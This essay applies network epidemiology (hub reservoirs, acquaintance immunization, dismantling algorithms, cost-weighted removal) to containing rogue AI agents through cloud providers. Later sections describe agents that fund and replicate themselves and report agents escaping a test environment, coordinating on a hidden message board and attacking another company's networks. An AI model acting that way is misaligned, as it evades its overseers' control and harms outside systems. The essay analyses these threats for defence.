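The mean-field equations behind all these formulas leave out the way a hub and its neighbours reinfect each other in the SIS model. Imagine a hub with k neighbours that have no other links. While it is infected, the hub infects about λk of them, and each of these passes the infection back with a probability of about λ before recovering. The hub can therefore expect about λ²k reinfections, so the infection can sustain itself around the hub if

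k > 1/λ²

A hub needs 16 links to meet this condition at λ = 0.25 and 400 at λ = 0.05. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* derives the same condition from the equations for a hub and its neighbours, and concludes that the largest hub sets the whole network's threshold if gamma is above 2.5. The threshold is then about 1/√k_max, where k_max is the largest hub's number of links. In a Barabási-Albert network of a million nodes with m = 3, the largest hub has about 3,000 links, so the threshold is about 0.018 instead of 0.048.

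A hub can sustain an infection for a time that grows exponentially with its number of links. When the hub recovers, the chance that none of its infected neighbours reinfects it is roughly exp(−λ²k), where λ is the infection rate and k is the hub's number of links (Jacob, Linker and Mörters, 2024, *Metastability of the contact process on slowly evolving scale-free networks*). At λ = 0.04, which is below the mean-field threshold, a hub with 3,000 links would sustain the infection for about 120 recovery periods.

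This mechanism works even when ⟨k²⟩ is finite. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, proved that it removes the SIS threshold in infinite networks even when gamma is above 3. Their proof follows the best-connected nodes, called stars. A star is "lit" when enough of its neighbours are infected, and it stays lit long enough to relight stars that have gone out, even through chains of ordinary nodes. The number of lit stars then behaves like a random walk with a strong upward drift, and more than three quarters of the stars remain lit for an extremely long time.

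Some physicists still doubted that such activity amounts to an epidemic, because hubs without direct links to each other would infect only their own surroundings. Boguñá and colleagues answered that distant hubs can reinfect each other. The chance of reaching another hub falls exponentially with distance, but in small-world networks distances grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, while the time a hub holds the infection grows exponentially with its degree. If the degree distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential, the longer infection time outweighs the distance in a large enough network, and the hubs keep reinfecting each other. Their simulations at gammas of 3.5 and 4 agreed. Networks with long paths can keep a threshold.

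For targeted immunization, the correction matters most when the infection spreads slowly. The mean-field formula puts the cap on degree at m·exp(1/(mλ)), which grows exponentially as λ falls. *Targeted immunisation thresholds for the contact process on power-law trees* (Fernley and Jacob, 2023) proved that for a gamma above 2.5 and up to 3, the cap has to be much lower, of the order of ln(1/λ)/λ². The logarithm appears because a hub has to hold the infection for about 1/λ to be likely to infect a particular neighbour. At λ = 0.02 and m = 3, hubs with fewer than about 50 million links would not be immunized under the mean-field formula, whereas the corrected cap is of the order of 10,000. The proof does not determine the exact constant, and it applies to very small λ on random trees that locally resemble large scale-free networks.

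At λ = 0.25, the correction makes little difference because the mean-field cap of about ten links is already below the 16 that a hub needs to act as a reservoir. For the same reason, reservoirs are unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 16%. They also matter little when gamma is below 2.5, as on the Internet map, because the infection can spread through the many links among well-connected nodes without persisting at any one hub.

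### What the models assume

All of these results assume that the links are fixed, or at least that immunization does not change them. Reservoirs depend on fixed links, because a hub needs the same neighbours to reinfect it. Jacob and colleagues analysed networks in which each node replaces all its links from time to time. Even slow replacement shortens the time a hub can hold the infection, from exponential in its degree to a power of its degree. If the replacement rate rises faster than the square root of the degree, hubs stop being reservoirs and the threshold returns when gamma is above 3. When gamma is below 3, the infection persists at any spreading rate, however fast the links change. Nodes in this model replace their links at random moments, so it does not cover an adversary that looks for new contacts because a hub has become immune.

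The standard models also assume that an infected hub uses all its links, so that a node with 1,000 links spreads the infection 1,000 times as fast as a node with one. Yang and colleagues instead let every infected node make the same number of contacts, A, in each time step. The threshold was 1/A on every kind of network they tried. With A = 2 and λ = 0.8 on a Barabási-Albert network, random immunization had to cover only about 35% of the nodes, proportional immunization 14% and targeted immunization 7%. Hubs were still the best targets, because they catch the infection more often and contacts with immune hubs don't spread it. But random immunization became workable, so the case for targeting is weaker wherever hubs are limited in how fast they can pass the infection on.

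These calculations assume complete immunity, and the result is quite sensitive to that assumption. In the million-node network with m = 3 and λ = 0.25, R starts at about 5.2, and by the mean-field formula, making the top 7% of nodes fully immune lowers it to 1. If their protection blocks only 90% of infections, R stays at about 1.4 and the infection persists, because the largest hubs have so many links that even a tenth of their exposure contributes substantially to R. In an infinite network, protection that let through any fraction of infections would remove the threshold again.

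Targeted and proportional immunization require the defender to know each node's degree. Dezső and Barabási considered this the main practical obstacle, because nobody has a list of how many sexual partners each person has had or which email accounts are hubs. Their hub-biased cures tolerate mistakes but still require some way to tell hubs from other nodes. A defender without a map of the network can do this by choosing nodes at random and getting the name of one contact from each.

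## Acquaintance immunization as a way to reach hubs without a map

*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed this procedure and called it acquaintance immunization. Each person names a random contact, and the defender immunizes that contact. The person who answered stays unprotected unless somebody else names them. The defender never has to count anyone's links or compare answers from different parts of the network.

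### Why contacts are better connected

The method relies on the friendship paradox, which Feld (1991), in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*, explained with a simple count. Someone with 40 friends appears on 40 people's lists of friends, while someone with one friend appears on one list. If you put all the lists together, the average number of friends of the people on them is

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + variance/⟨k⟩

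The average degree at the end of a link, κ, exceeds the average degree of all nodes whenever nodes differ in degree. At one high school in Feld's data, 146 girls had 2.7 friends on average, and their friends had 3.4.

A star network is an extreme case. Suppose it has a hub and nine outer nodes, each linked only to the hub. Picking a node at random selects the hub with probability 0.1. Picking a random neighbor of a random node selects it with probability 0.9, because the hub is the only neighbor of each outer node.

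The hub has only half of the 18 link ends, so following a random link would find it with a probability of 0.5. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) distinguishes following a random link from asking a random node for a contact. Following a random link reaches nodes in proportion to their degree. When you ask a random node for a contact, the result also depends on who is linked to whom, since a node gets named more often if its neighbours have few other contacts. The two methods agree on average if the links are random apart from the degrees. Each question then leads to a particular node of degree k with a probability of k/(N⟨k⟩), where N is the number of nodes.

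The arrangement of the links can remove the advantage. Feld considered 16 people, four with three friends each and twelve with one. If the popular people are friends only with unpopular ones, a random person's random friend has 2.5 friends on average. If the popular people are friends only with each other, the average is 1.5, the same as for a random person. *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion* (2021) introduces a measure of this arrangement, called inversity, which is positive when well-connected nodes tend to have poorly connected neighbours.

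### The condition for stopping an infection

Suppose that the defender asks an average of s questions per node, choosing at random whom to ask each time. A node with k links names a particular contact with a probability of 1/k per question, so the chance that it never names that contact is e^(−s/k). Let ν (nu) be the average of this chance over the nodes at the ends of links. Cohen and colleagues showed that the infection is at its threshold when

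Σ [kP(k)/⟨k⟩] (k − 1) ν^(k−2) e^(−2s/k) = 1/T

Σ is a sum over all degrees, and T is again the probability that an infected node passes the infection along a given link. The first factor is the chance that a link leads to a node of degree k, and the second is the number of links onward from that node. If s is zero, the last two factors equal 1, and the formula reduces to the percolation condition T(κ − 1) = 1.

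The last two factors give the chance that immunization leaves a path open through a node in the middle of a chain of infection. One of the node's neighbours infects it, and it infects another. Since being named makes a node immune, none of its other k − 2 neighbours can have named it, which has probability ν^(k−2). For the same reason, it can't have named either neighbour in the chain, which has probability e^(−2s/k).

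The factor ν^(k−2) is what makes the method effective against hubs. Even if ν is only slightly below 1, a node with 100 links is unlikely to escape being named. The critical immunized fraction is

g_c = 1 − Σ P(k)ν^k

evaluated at the value of s that satisfies the condition. It is smaller than s because some questions lead to nodes that are already immune.

The table shows how much this helps in the network with ten hubs among 1,000 nodes, where a spreading rate of 0.1 in the SIR model gives a T of 0.09 and an R of about 2. It lists the approximate average numbers needed to bring R down to 1, including for a version that immunizes only nodes named at least twice.

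| Method | Questions asked | Nodes immunized | Hubs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random immunization | none | 490 | 5 |
| Acquaintance immunization | 49 | 45 | 6 |
| Only nodes named at least twice | 110 | 10 | 6 |
| Targeted immunization | full map needed | 6 | 6 |

All four methods have to immunize about half of the hubs, but they differ greatly in how many ordinary nodes they also immunize. Immunizing a node only after it has been named twice more than doubles the number of questions but avoids most of the wasted immunizations. With only ten hubs, results vary by chance, so a careful defender would ask more questions than the table gives.

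### Results on other networks

Cohen and colleagues mainly studied the worst case, in which the infection always transmits and the defender has to break up the network. In scale-free networks with gamma between 2 and 3, random immunization has to cover nearly every node, while acquaintance immunization needs to cover only about 25%. Immunizing only nodes named at least twice lowers this fraction further, and requiring more namings lowers it again.

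Acquaintance immunization needs no map of the network, but against a very contagious infection the defender must still contact a large part of the population. At a gamma of 2.5, the defender has to ask roughly 0.81 questions per node, and each immunized node is named about three times on average. Asking each person for more than one contact reduces the number of people questioned to about 0.4 per node.

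The advantage does not depend on a power law. Cohen and colleagues also tried a bimodal network, in which most nodes have around three links and a small group has more. The critical fraction fell considerably even when they merged the two groups into one with fairly similar degrees. The method also worked in assortative networks, where well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, although Feld's example shows that extreme sorting would make it fail. People mostly know others nearby, but acquaintance immunization still did considerably better than random immunization in simulations of a million nodes that linked to their neighbours on a map. Both methods needed high coverage in those simulations because every node had at least four links.

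Cohen and colleagues expected people to manipulate this method less than one based on how many contacts they claim to have, because people can't get themselves immunized by exaggerating their own popularity. As a further safeguard, they suggested occasionally skipping a named contact and immunizing a few people at random.

### Asking for a little more information

A defender can do much better by instead asking each random node for a contact with more links than itself, or for one with at least a certain number of links. If the node has no such contact, the defender moves on to another. Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) tested this approach in *Improving immunization strategies* on networks of roughly 10,000 members of an online community, linked by messages, guestbook entries or flirt requests, and on a model network with a gamma of 2.5.

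Requiring the named contact to have at least seven links lowered the critical immunized fraction from about 26% to about 6%, close to the result of targeted immunization. A minimum of four links kept it below 10%, so misjudging how many links a contact has does little harm. Asking for a better-connected contact gave a result between the original method and the seven-link minimum, but it is probably the easiest question to answer. These versions require somewhat more questions, because some people have no suitable contact.

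However, if the minimum is too high, too few nodes are above it to stop the infection. If everyone names their best-connected contact, nearly all the answers will be the same few hubs, and the network may never break up.

A defender who can move through a network but cannot survey random nodes can use a random walk instead. The defender starts anywhere, repeatedly follows a random link, and immunizes every node along the way. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that this is as effective as acquaintance immunization, because the walk also visits nodes in proportion to their degree. When links differ in strength, choosing contacts with strong links works better than choosing any contact.

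### Tests of the principle on people

If named contacts are better connected than random people, they should also catch an infection sooner. *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks* (Christakis and Fowler, 2010) tested this during the flu season of autumn 2009. The study followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates and 425 students whom the first group had named as friends. Based on medical staff's diagnoses, the outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends. Students' ratings of their own popularity did not predict earlier infection, which supports asking other people instead.

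The size of the lead is uncertain. It was only 3.2 days for self-reported flu symptoms, and medical staff diagnosed only about 60 students, roughly 8% of the sample. The study also covered a single outbreak and did not test whether immunizing the friends would have stopped it.

Two randomized trials in Honduras used friend nomination to spread something useful, so they test it as a way to choose people but don't test immunizing them. In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (2015), Kim, Hwong and colleagues introduced multivitamins and chlorine for drinking water to 32 villages through 5% of the residents. These first recipients were random villagers, friends named by random villagers, or the most popular villagers, meaning those named most often. They passed on tickets for the products. Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the multivitamin tickets when the researchers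 started with named friends, 66.2% with random villagers and 61.0% with the most popular. For chlorine, the choice made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the most popular villagers did badly because they tend to be friends with each other, so their efforts overlapped.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a larger trial with 24,702 people in 176 villages. The researchers gave households 22 months of education about maternal and child health and measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. Choosing named friends was more efficient than choosing households at random for 34 of these outcomes, and reduced the share of households that needed the programme by 7.4% on average. When the researchers counted only households that had received most of the visits, the advantage appeared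 in 93 outcomes but averaged only 2.9%.

The friendship paradox predicts a modest gain in such villages. Households had 7.7 close connections on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. By Feld's formula, the household at the end of a random link has about 11, less than one and a half times the average. In the network with ten hubs, the node at the end of a random link has almost four times the average number of connections. The trials therefore support the principle but don't show how well it would work in a network with very large hubs.

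### From contacts to suppliers

The same kind of sampling could help find the services that online abuse depends on. An investigator could take a random sample of abusive accounts and record every service each one used, such as a hosting company or a payment processor. Each service would turn up in proportion to the number of abusive accounts that use it, so the most used services would tend to appear first. This is an inference from the mathematics, and none of the studies above tested it on suppliers. Feld describes a close parallel in class sizes, where a sample of students mostly reports large classes because most students are in them. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggested that efforts against terrorist networks concentrate on removing people named by another member.

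A small sample is enough to find a dominant service. If 30% of abusive accounts use a service, a random sample of ten accounts will miss it only about 3% of the time. But a service used by 1% of abusive accounts will be missing from about 90% of samples that size and 37% of samples of 100. The method is therefore poor at finding the smaller services abusers could switch to, and a high count doesn't make a service a chokepoint.

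The sample is unlikely to be random, because known abusive accounts are the ones that somebody caught. A company that looks hard for abuse and reports it will appear too often, while one that never checks may not appear at all, even if abusers prefer it. Accounts are often not independent either. A hundred accounts run by one operator may all use the same service, making it look far more important than it is. Counting operators instead of accounts would help, but investigators may not know who runs each account.

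Hidden use is harder to correct, because a larger sample doesn't reveal it. If an account buys through a reseller, the records may show only the reseller, not its supplier. If the account uses stolen access, the records may point to the victim. Investigators can sometimes uncover these connections by becoming customers, as researchers did by making test purchases from spammers.

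## Better targets than the largest hubs, and the cost of removing a hub

Removing hubs in order of degree is not the most efficient way to break up a network, because a node's degree is the number of links it has, regardless of where they lead. Two hubs with the same neighbours are partly redundant, and a node with just two links may be the only connection between two large clusters.

A network of 41 nodes could have two groups of 20, joined by a single go-between. Each group has two hubs and 18 ordinary members. Each hub links to the other hub and all 18 ordinary members of its group, so it has 19 links. The go-between has only two links, one to an ordinary member of each group. A defender who wants no connected piece to have more than 20 nodes can remove just the go-between, which separates the two groups. Removing the nodes with the most links first takes four removals. Removing one hub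 from each group leaves the other 39 nodes connected, because each group's second hub still links to all its ordinary members, and removing a third hub still leaves a piece of 21.

The right target also depends on the goal. If the defender wanted to isolate nearly every node, the four hubs would be the right choice and the go-between would hardly matter.

### Methods that look beyond degree

The simplest improvement is to recount the links after each removal, since a node that has lost its neighbours is no longer a hub. A defender can also recalculate betweenness, which would find the go-between at once because that node lies on the shortest paths between 400 of the 820 pairs of nodes. But betweenness depends on the whole network, and *Inverse targeting* (2011) describes recalculating it as extremely demanding. This left recalculated degree as the usual choice for large networks.

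Equal graph partitioning immunizes the nodes that separate a network into clusters of about equal size. Chen, Paul and colleagues argued in *Finding a Better Immunization Strategy* (2008) that removing hubs wastes many doses on cutting off very small clusters, which are no danger. Their algorithm first divides the network into two clusters and a group of separators between them. It tries moving each separator into one of the clusters, which may turn some of its neighbours into separators, and keeps the change if the number of separators falls. To limit an outbreak to 5% of the network, for instance, the defender repeats the division to make 20 clusters and immunizes only the separators.

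Collective influence is a score for single nodes that takes their surroundings into account. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, define it as

CI_ℓ(i) = (k_i − 1) Σ (k_j − 1)

where k_i is the degree of node i and the sum covers all nodes j exactly ℓ steps away. The defender removes the node with the highest score, updates the degrees of its neighbours, recalculates the scores and repeats this until the giant component is gone. At ℓ = 0 the ranking is the same as by degree.

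In the example, each hub links to everyone in its group, including the go-between's contacts there. At ℓ = 1, each hub scores 666 and the go-between scores 4. At ℓ = 2, the go-between scores 72 because all four hubs are two steps away from it, while each hub scores only 18. Morone and Makse call such poorly connected nodes surrounded by hubs "weak nodes".

The score comes from percolation theory. For a particular network, κ − 1 corresponds to the factor by which the number of walks grows with each added step, counting only walks that never turn straight back along a link. The giant component disappears when this factor falls to 1, and a node's collective influence is an estimate of how much removing that node lowers the factor. The derivation assumes that the network has few short loops.

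Decycling methods remove nodes until no loops are left. The remaining trees are easy to break up, since removing less than 0.1% of a tree's nodes is enough to leave no piece larger than 1,000 nodes. *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016) builds on this idea with a three-stage algorithm called Min-Sum. The algorithm first looks for a small set of nodes whose removal breaks all the loops. It does this by message passing, which means repeatedly updating numbers attached to the links until they settle. It then breaks up the trees. Finally, it puts back any removed nodes it can without making the largest piece too big. This last step matters in real networks, where many loops are short and breaking them does little to divide the network.

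*Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks* (Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou, 2016) presents a much simpler method called CoreHD. It sets aside nodes with a single link until no such nodes are left, then removes the node with the most links in the remaining core, and repeats both steps. This avoids wasting removals on hubs on branches outside all the loops.

### How many nodes the methods need

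The methods are easiest to compare on a random graph with an average degree of 3.5. The first two figures follow from the percolation formulas given earlier. The others are from Zdeborová and colleagues, except the figure for Min-Sum, which Braunstein and colleagues tested on a similar graph.

| Method | Nodes removed to break up the network |
|---|---|
| Random | 71% |
| Original degree order | 31% |
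| Recalculated degree | 22.3% |
| Collective influence | 20.1% |
| CoreHD | 18.5% |
| Min-Sum | 17.8% |
| Belief propagation, another message-passing method | 17.8% |
| Estimated optimum | 17.5% |

Targeting nodes by degree provides most of the gain over random removal, and recalculating degree as nodes are removed provides most of the rest. There is more room for improvement on real networks. On a map of the Internet with 20,556 domains, Chen and colleagues needed about 50% fewer doses with equal partitioning than with either version of degree targeting. On a network of Swedish workplaces, linked when employees shared a household, they needed about 15% fewer doses than with recalculated degree. They suggest that partitioning works well on real networks because these already contain communities that are easy to separate. In simulated SIR outbreaks, equal partitioning also led to 5 to 10 times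 fewer infections than the original degree order with the same number of doses.

Some published differences between methods are partly due to the final step of putting nodes back. Braunstein and colleagues broke a Twitter network of 532,000 users into pieces of fewer than 1,000 users by removing 3.4% of all users, compared with 5.6% using collective influence. But adding the final step to collective influence reduced its number of removals by 32%, which would bring 5.6% down to about 3.8%.

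Braunstein and colleagues also disputed the importance of weak nodes. On a random graph with an average degree of 6, sparing every node with fewer than five links made the set that had to be removed only about 0.2% larger. But random graphs have no separate clusters for a weak node to connect, so weak nodes that do connect clusters may still matter in other networks.

How well a set of targets works depends on the combination of nodes as well as the importance of each one. Braunstein and colleagues ran their algorithm 1,000 times on one random graph and got 1,000 different sets of almost the same size, any two of which shared 82% of their nodes on average. Removing any one of these sets broke up the network with 17.8% of its nodes, but removing the nodes that appeared most often across the sets took 20.1%. This variety helps defenders because the algorithm can exempt nodes that nobody is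 able or willing to remove, and often another set works nearly as well.

No method is best on every network. Artime and colleagues compared 13 versions of these and other methods on dozens of real networks, measuring how quickly the largest component shrank throughout the removal. On social networks, recalculated degree was on average 23% worse than the best method for each network. On technological networks it was more than five times worse, mostly because of road maps and power grids, which have few large hubs to remove. The best average result came from a machine-learning method trained on small networks with known optimal solutions, combined with putting nodes back.

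By late 2026, the leading simple methods performed almost equally well. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, tested seven on a friendship network of 2,539 American school students. Each had to remove 43% to 46% of the students to break up the network, compared with 83% for random removal. The students had about eight friends each, and dense networks take many removals to break up whatever the method. In a denser network of private messages, with 32 links per node, even the best of the seven had to remove 58% of the nodes. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay also found no clear benefit from using collective influence instead of degree in their own decycling method.

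A half-finished attempt to break up a network may achieve very little. In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues, 2026), removing links in a nearly optimal order made the giant component vanish abruptly, in networks with and without large hubs. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay saw something similar when removing nodes. After one method removed about 15% of the nodes, which broke every loop, the largest component still held two thirds of the network. A partial removal can still be enough to stop a less contagious infection.

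### When hubs cost more to remove

All these comparisons count nodes, as if every removal cost the same. *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2017) instead defines the cost of removing a node as the number of links removed with it. A hub with 100 links then costs as much to remove as 50 separate nodes with two links each.

They varied the budget from zero to all of the links and averaged the largest remaining component's share of the network. A lower average is better for the defender.

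| Network | Random nodes | Hubs first | Min-Sum | Selected links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Internet domains | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Scale-free, gamma 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Scale-free, gamma 3.5 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Power grid | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

On the first three networks, removing the hubs first was no better than removing nodes at random, and on the blogs it was much worse. It still worked better than random removal on the last two, which have fewer links per node. Cutting only the links between clusters worked far better than removing nodes on every network, since most of a hub's links do not hold the network together.

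A defender who can only remove whole nodes can include the cost of removal when searching for which ones to remove. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2018) gives each link a weight based on the cost of removing the nodes at its ends. The algorithm searches for a low-cost way to cut the network in two, then for the lowest-cost set of nodes that touches every cut link, and repeats both steps on the parts.

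On a social network of hamster owners, Min-Sum shrank the largest component to 80% of its original size by removing only 5% of the nodes, but those nodes included all the large hubs and had 40% of the links. With cost measured in links, random removal at the same cost shrank the component slightly more, to about 75%. The cost-aware method spared the hubs and reached 80% at half the cost, or 62% at the full cost. Cost can also be measured by something other than degree, such as passengers in a network of the world's airports. Shrinking that network's largest component to 80% meant closing airports with 25% of all passengers under Min-Sum, but only 6% under the cost-aware method.

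*Containing epidemic outbreaks by message-passing techniques* (2013) reports that on a network of 34 karate club members, with the cost of immunizing each member tied to their number of connections, the best plans immunized more people but cost less overall.

The case for sparing hubs is weaker if the goal is to lower R rather than break up the network. In the mean-field formula for R, making a node with k links immune removes k² from the sum of squared degrees. If the cost of immunizing a node is k, the reduction per unit of cost is also k, so it is still largest for hubs. In the network with ten hubs among 1,000 nodes, the hubs have 1,050 link ends in total, and immunizing them lowers R from 2.25 to 0.41 at a spreading rate of 0.1. Immunizing 210 ordinary nodes with the same total lowers R only to 2.16. By this formula, ordinary nodes give a larger reduction per unit of cost only when cost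 grows faster than the square of degree.

### What it costs to shut down a provider

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, suggests how much removing a provider would harm its lawful customers. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a fault in AWS's automation erased the address record of a widely used database service in its Northern Virginia region. Amazon reported that the database service recovered in about three hours, but the failure had spread to other services, and some customers had trouble starting new servers until about 14 hours after the fault began.

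People lost access to Snapchat, Signal and the payment app Venmo, and in Britain to Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Downdetector, a site that collects fault reports, received more than 17 million of them from over 60 countries, involving more than 3,500 companies. These reports don't measure how many people were affected or how much money was lost. The outage was confined to one region and lasted less than a day. Permanently shutting down the whole company would be far more disruptive, even if advance notice gave customers time to move.

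Hardening avoids most of this harm. It is more like cutting selected links than removing a node, although the provider has to work out which customers to refuse. Suppose that 100 of a provider's million customers are running rogue agents, and that a check catches 90 of them but wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. The provider then turns away about 10,000 lawful customers, or 111 for each rogue customer it catches. Shutting the provider down would cut off about 10,000 lawful customers for each rogue one.

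These numbers are only illustrative, but when abuse is rare, even an accurate check refuses more innocent customers than abusers. Some of those innocent customers may depend on the service for their business, and someone has to handle their appeals. The provider also has to keep the check working as abusers adapt. Ten rogue customers also remain, so hardening may have to cover more providers than removal would.

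Hardening providers instead of shutting them down can also make the largest ones attractive targets again. The total cost of checking customers rises with their number, but much of the cost of building a detection system is fixed, so a large provider can often protect itself at a lower cost per customer than a small one. The harm from a shutdown, by contrast, grows with every customer the provider serves.

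## Whether a dominant supplier is a hub in the epidemic sense

Unlike a hub in an epidemic, a cloud provider does not obviously catch anything or pass it on. Rogue AI agents may also replace the links that hardening a provider cuts. The case for hardening the largest providers first is therefore weaker than it would be if they were hubs.

### Agents that pay for their own hosting

Whether a dominant supplier is a hub matters most for agents that can choose among suppliers. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026), Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without ongoing human participation. They expect such agents to develop through four levels.

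At level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money, and can switch it off. An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs, including servers, fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host or one account, so shutting down that host or account can disable it however much money it has. At level 3, the agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere and treats every host as disposable. At level 4, it can also revise its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules.

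A provider is therefore a chokepoint for an agent at level 2 but only one of several suppliers for an agent at level 3. The paper's condition for persistence at level 3 is that copies start faster than defenders take them down. If each copy starts new ones at a steady rate and faces a steady risk of takedown, the reproduction number R is the first rate divided by the second, so this is the standard epidemic condition that R exceeds 1.

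Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist, but they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Even leading agents had low success rates, such as 2.5%, on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test made up of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to late 2026. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a model that in some configurations costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. The two figures come from different systems, but they suggest that a cheap model was close to breaking even.

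Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud providers, platforms or governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of such agents. An agent can spread its copies over several providers and jurisdictions, and a cryptocurrency wallet makes it less dependent on any single sponsor.

In an epidemic model, however, prevalence and existence are linked. Anything that lowers R also lowers prevalence, and once R is below 1, prevalence falls to zero. The claim is therefore true only if no realistic amount of control can bring R below 1. Agents could use several providers, so closing one may not be enough. But that possibility doesn't establish how many copies the other providers could host or how often an agent turned away by one would succeed at the next, and R depends on both.

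The claim does hold in a weaker sense, because people can keep launching new agents. When R is below 1, each launch leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting the first. At an R of 0.75, that is four copies before the line dies out. Repeated launches are plausible. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, describes self-sovereign agents as inevitable and reports meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of them on purpose. Control would then keep the number of copies proportional to the number of launches, rather than let the population grow by itself. Even so, Qu and colleagues point out that a few agents that are hard to shut down could do a lot of damage.

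### Contact networks and supply networks

Even the largest provider is not a hub in the epidemic sense. Epidemics spread over a contact network, but agents and providers form a supply network, which links agents only to the providers whose machines they run on. A provider that rents a server to a rogue agent does not become rogue, and its next customer is no more likely to become rogue.

Immunizing a hub in a contact network also makes its neighbours safer, because it closes one route of infection to them. Hardening a compute provider protects its own machines but can increase abuse at its competitors, because the agents it turns away may apply there instead.

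Rogue agents could depend on both contagion networks and supply networks. In their model of agent populations, Crawley and Tanaka count a new member whenever another active system joins and can help add more. The new member can be a copy running on newly acquired computing, or an already running AI system that the others recruited. Recruitment works like infection, since it needs a channel between two systems and turns one of them into a carrier. Starting a new copy requires a supplier, whether willing or not.

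Both kinds of dependence appeared in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. AI agents exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal testing environment, reached the internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents had created a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared vulnerabilities and coordinated attacks on outside systems. That board was a hub in the epidemic sense because it passed information from one agent to many.

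OpenAI's computers, however, were a chokepoint. As Hyperdimensional emphasizes, the agents never copied their weights, the numbers that make up a model, to outside machines. Somebody at OpenAI could have stopped them by cutting the power. Closing the message board would have disrupted their coordination but left every agent running.

A cloud provider can become a hub in the epidemic sense, meaning that it both catches an infection and passes it on. Its customers, or tenants, share systems such as the software that manages their servers. An intruder who starts in one tenant's account and takes over a shared system may expose many other tenants.

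The percolation argument from earlier sections, applied twice, gives the condition for such an outbreak to spread. Let u be the probability that an infected tenant compromises a given provider it uses, and v the probability that a compromised provider infects a given tenant. Follow a random link to a tenant and let κ_t be the average number of providers that tenant uses. Follow one to a provider and let κ_p be its average number of tenants. A newly infected tenant then leads to

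R = uv(κ_t − 1)(κ_p − 1)

infected tenants at other providers. If every tenant uses only one provider, κ_t is 1 and R is zero. The outbreak may reach everyone at the first provider, which could be a disaster in itself, but it goes no further.

Tenants that use more than one provider link the providers together. If κ_t is 1.1 and κ_p is a million, R reaches 1 even when a tenant compromises its provider only once in a thousand cases and a compromised provider infects only 1% of its tenants. These numbers are made up, but they show why very large providers matter here. The theory of targeted immunization applies to this kind of spread and implies that the shared systems of the largest providers should be secured first. It doesn't imply the same for providers that only rent out computing.

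A large supplier that recognizes a rogue agent could also delete every copy on its machines at once, an advantage that disease control lacks because patients recover one at a time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which measures an AI population in units of computing, points out that a failure of shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown can hit all the members of a lineage simultaneously.

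A sweep's benefit is brief if the surviving copies can still multiply. Suppose a sweep deletes 63% of all copies but changes nothing else. The population regrows to its former size in about one average copy lifetime if R is 2, and in about ten if R is 1.1. Sweeps are therefore much more useful once other measures have brought R close to 1.

### Whether market share measures degree

For a supplier, the obvious substitute for degree is market share. Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Together they had 61% of a market worth $168 billion that quarter. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, up from 61% two years before that. The total has therefore changed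 little, although Google's share has risen and Amazon's has fallen.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal companies. The three largest cloud providers contribute 26² + 19² + 16², or 1,293. The smaller companies in Haranas's figures, from Alibaba and Oracle at 4% each to a dozen with about 1%, bring the total to roughly 1,360, about the same as for seven equal companies. The US Department of Justice's merger guideline, *Guideline 1*, calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the cloud market as a whole is below that level.

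The index is closely related to the quantity κ in the epidemic formulas, since both square the size of each node. For cloud spending, an index of 1,360 means that two dollars picked at random have a 13.6% chance of having gone to the same company. The index describes the current market but doesn't show where customers would go if a company refused them. The largest supplier can therefore be a chokepoint in one market but not in another with the same index.

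Market share is also a rough measure of degree, even for lawful customers, because it counts money rather than links. One AI developer that spends billions of dollars adds more to a provider's share than many thousands of small businesses do, and a rogue agent's account might look more like a small business's.

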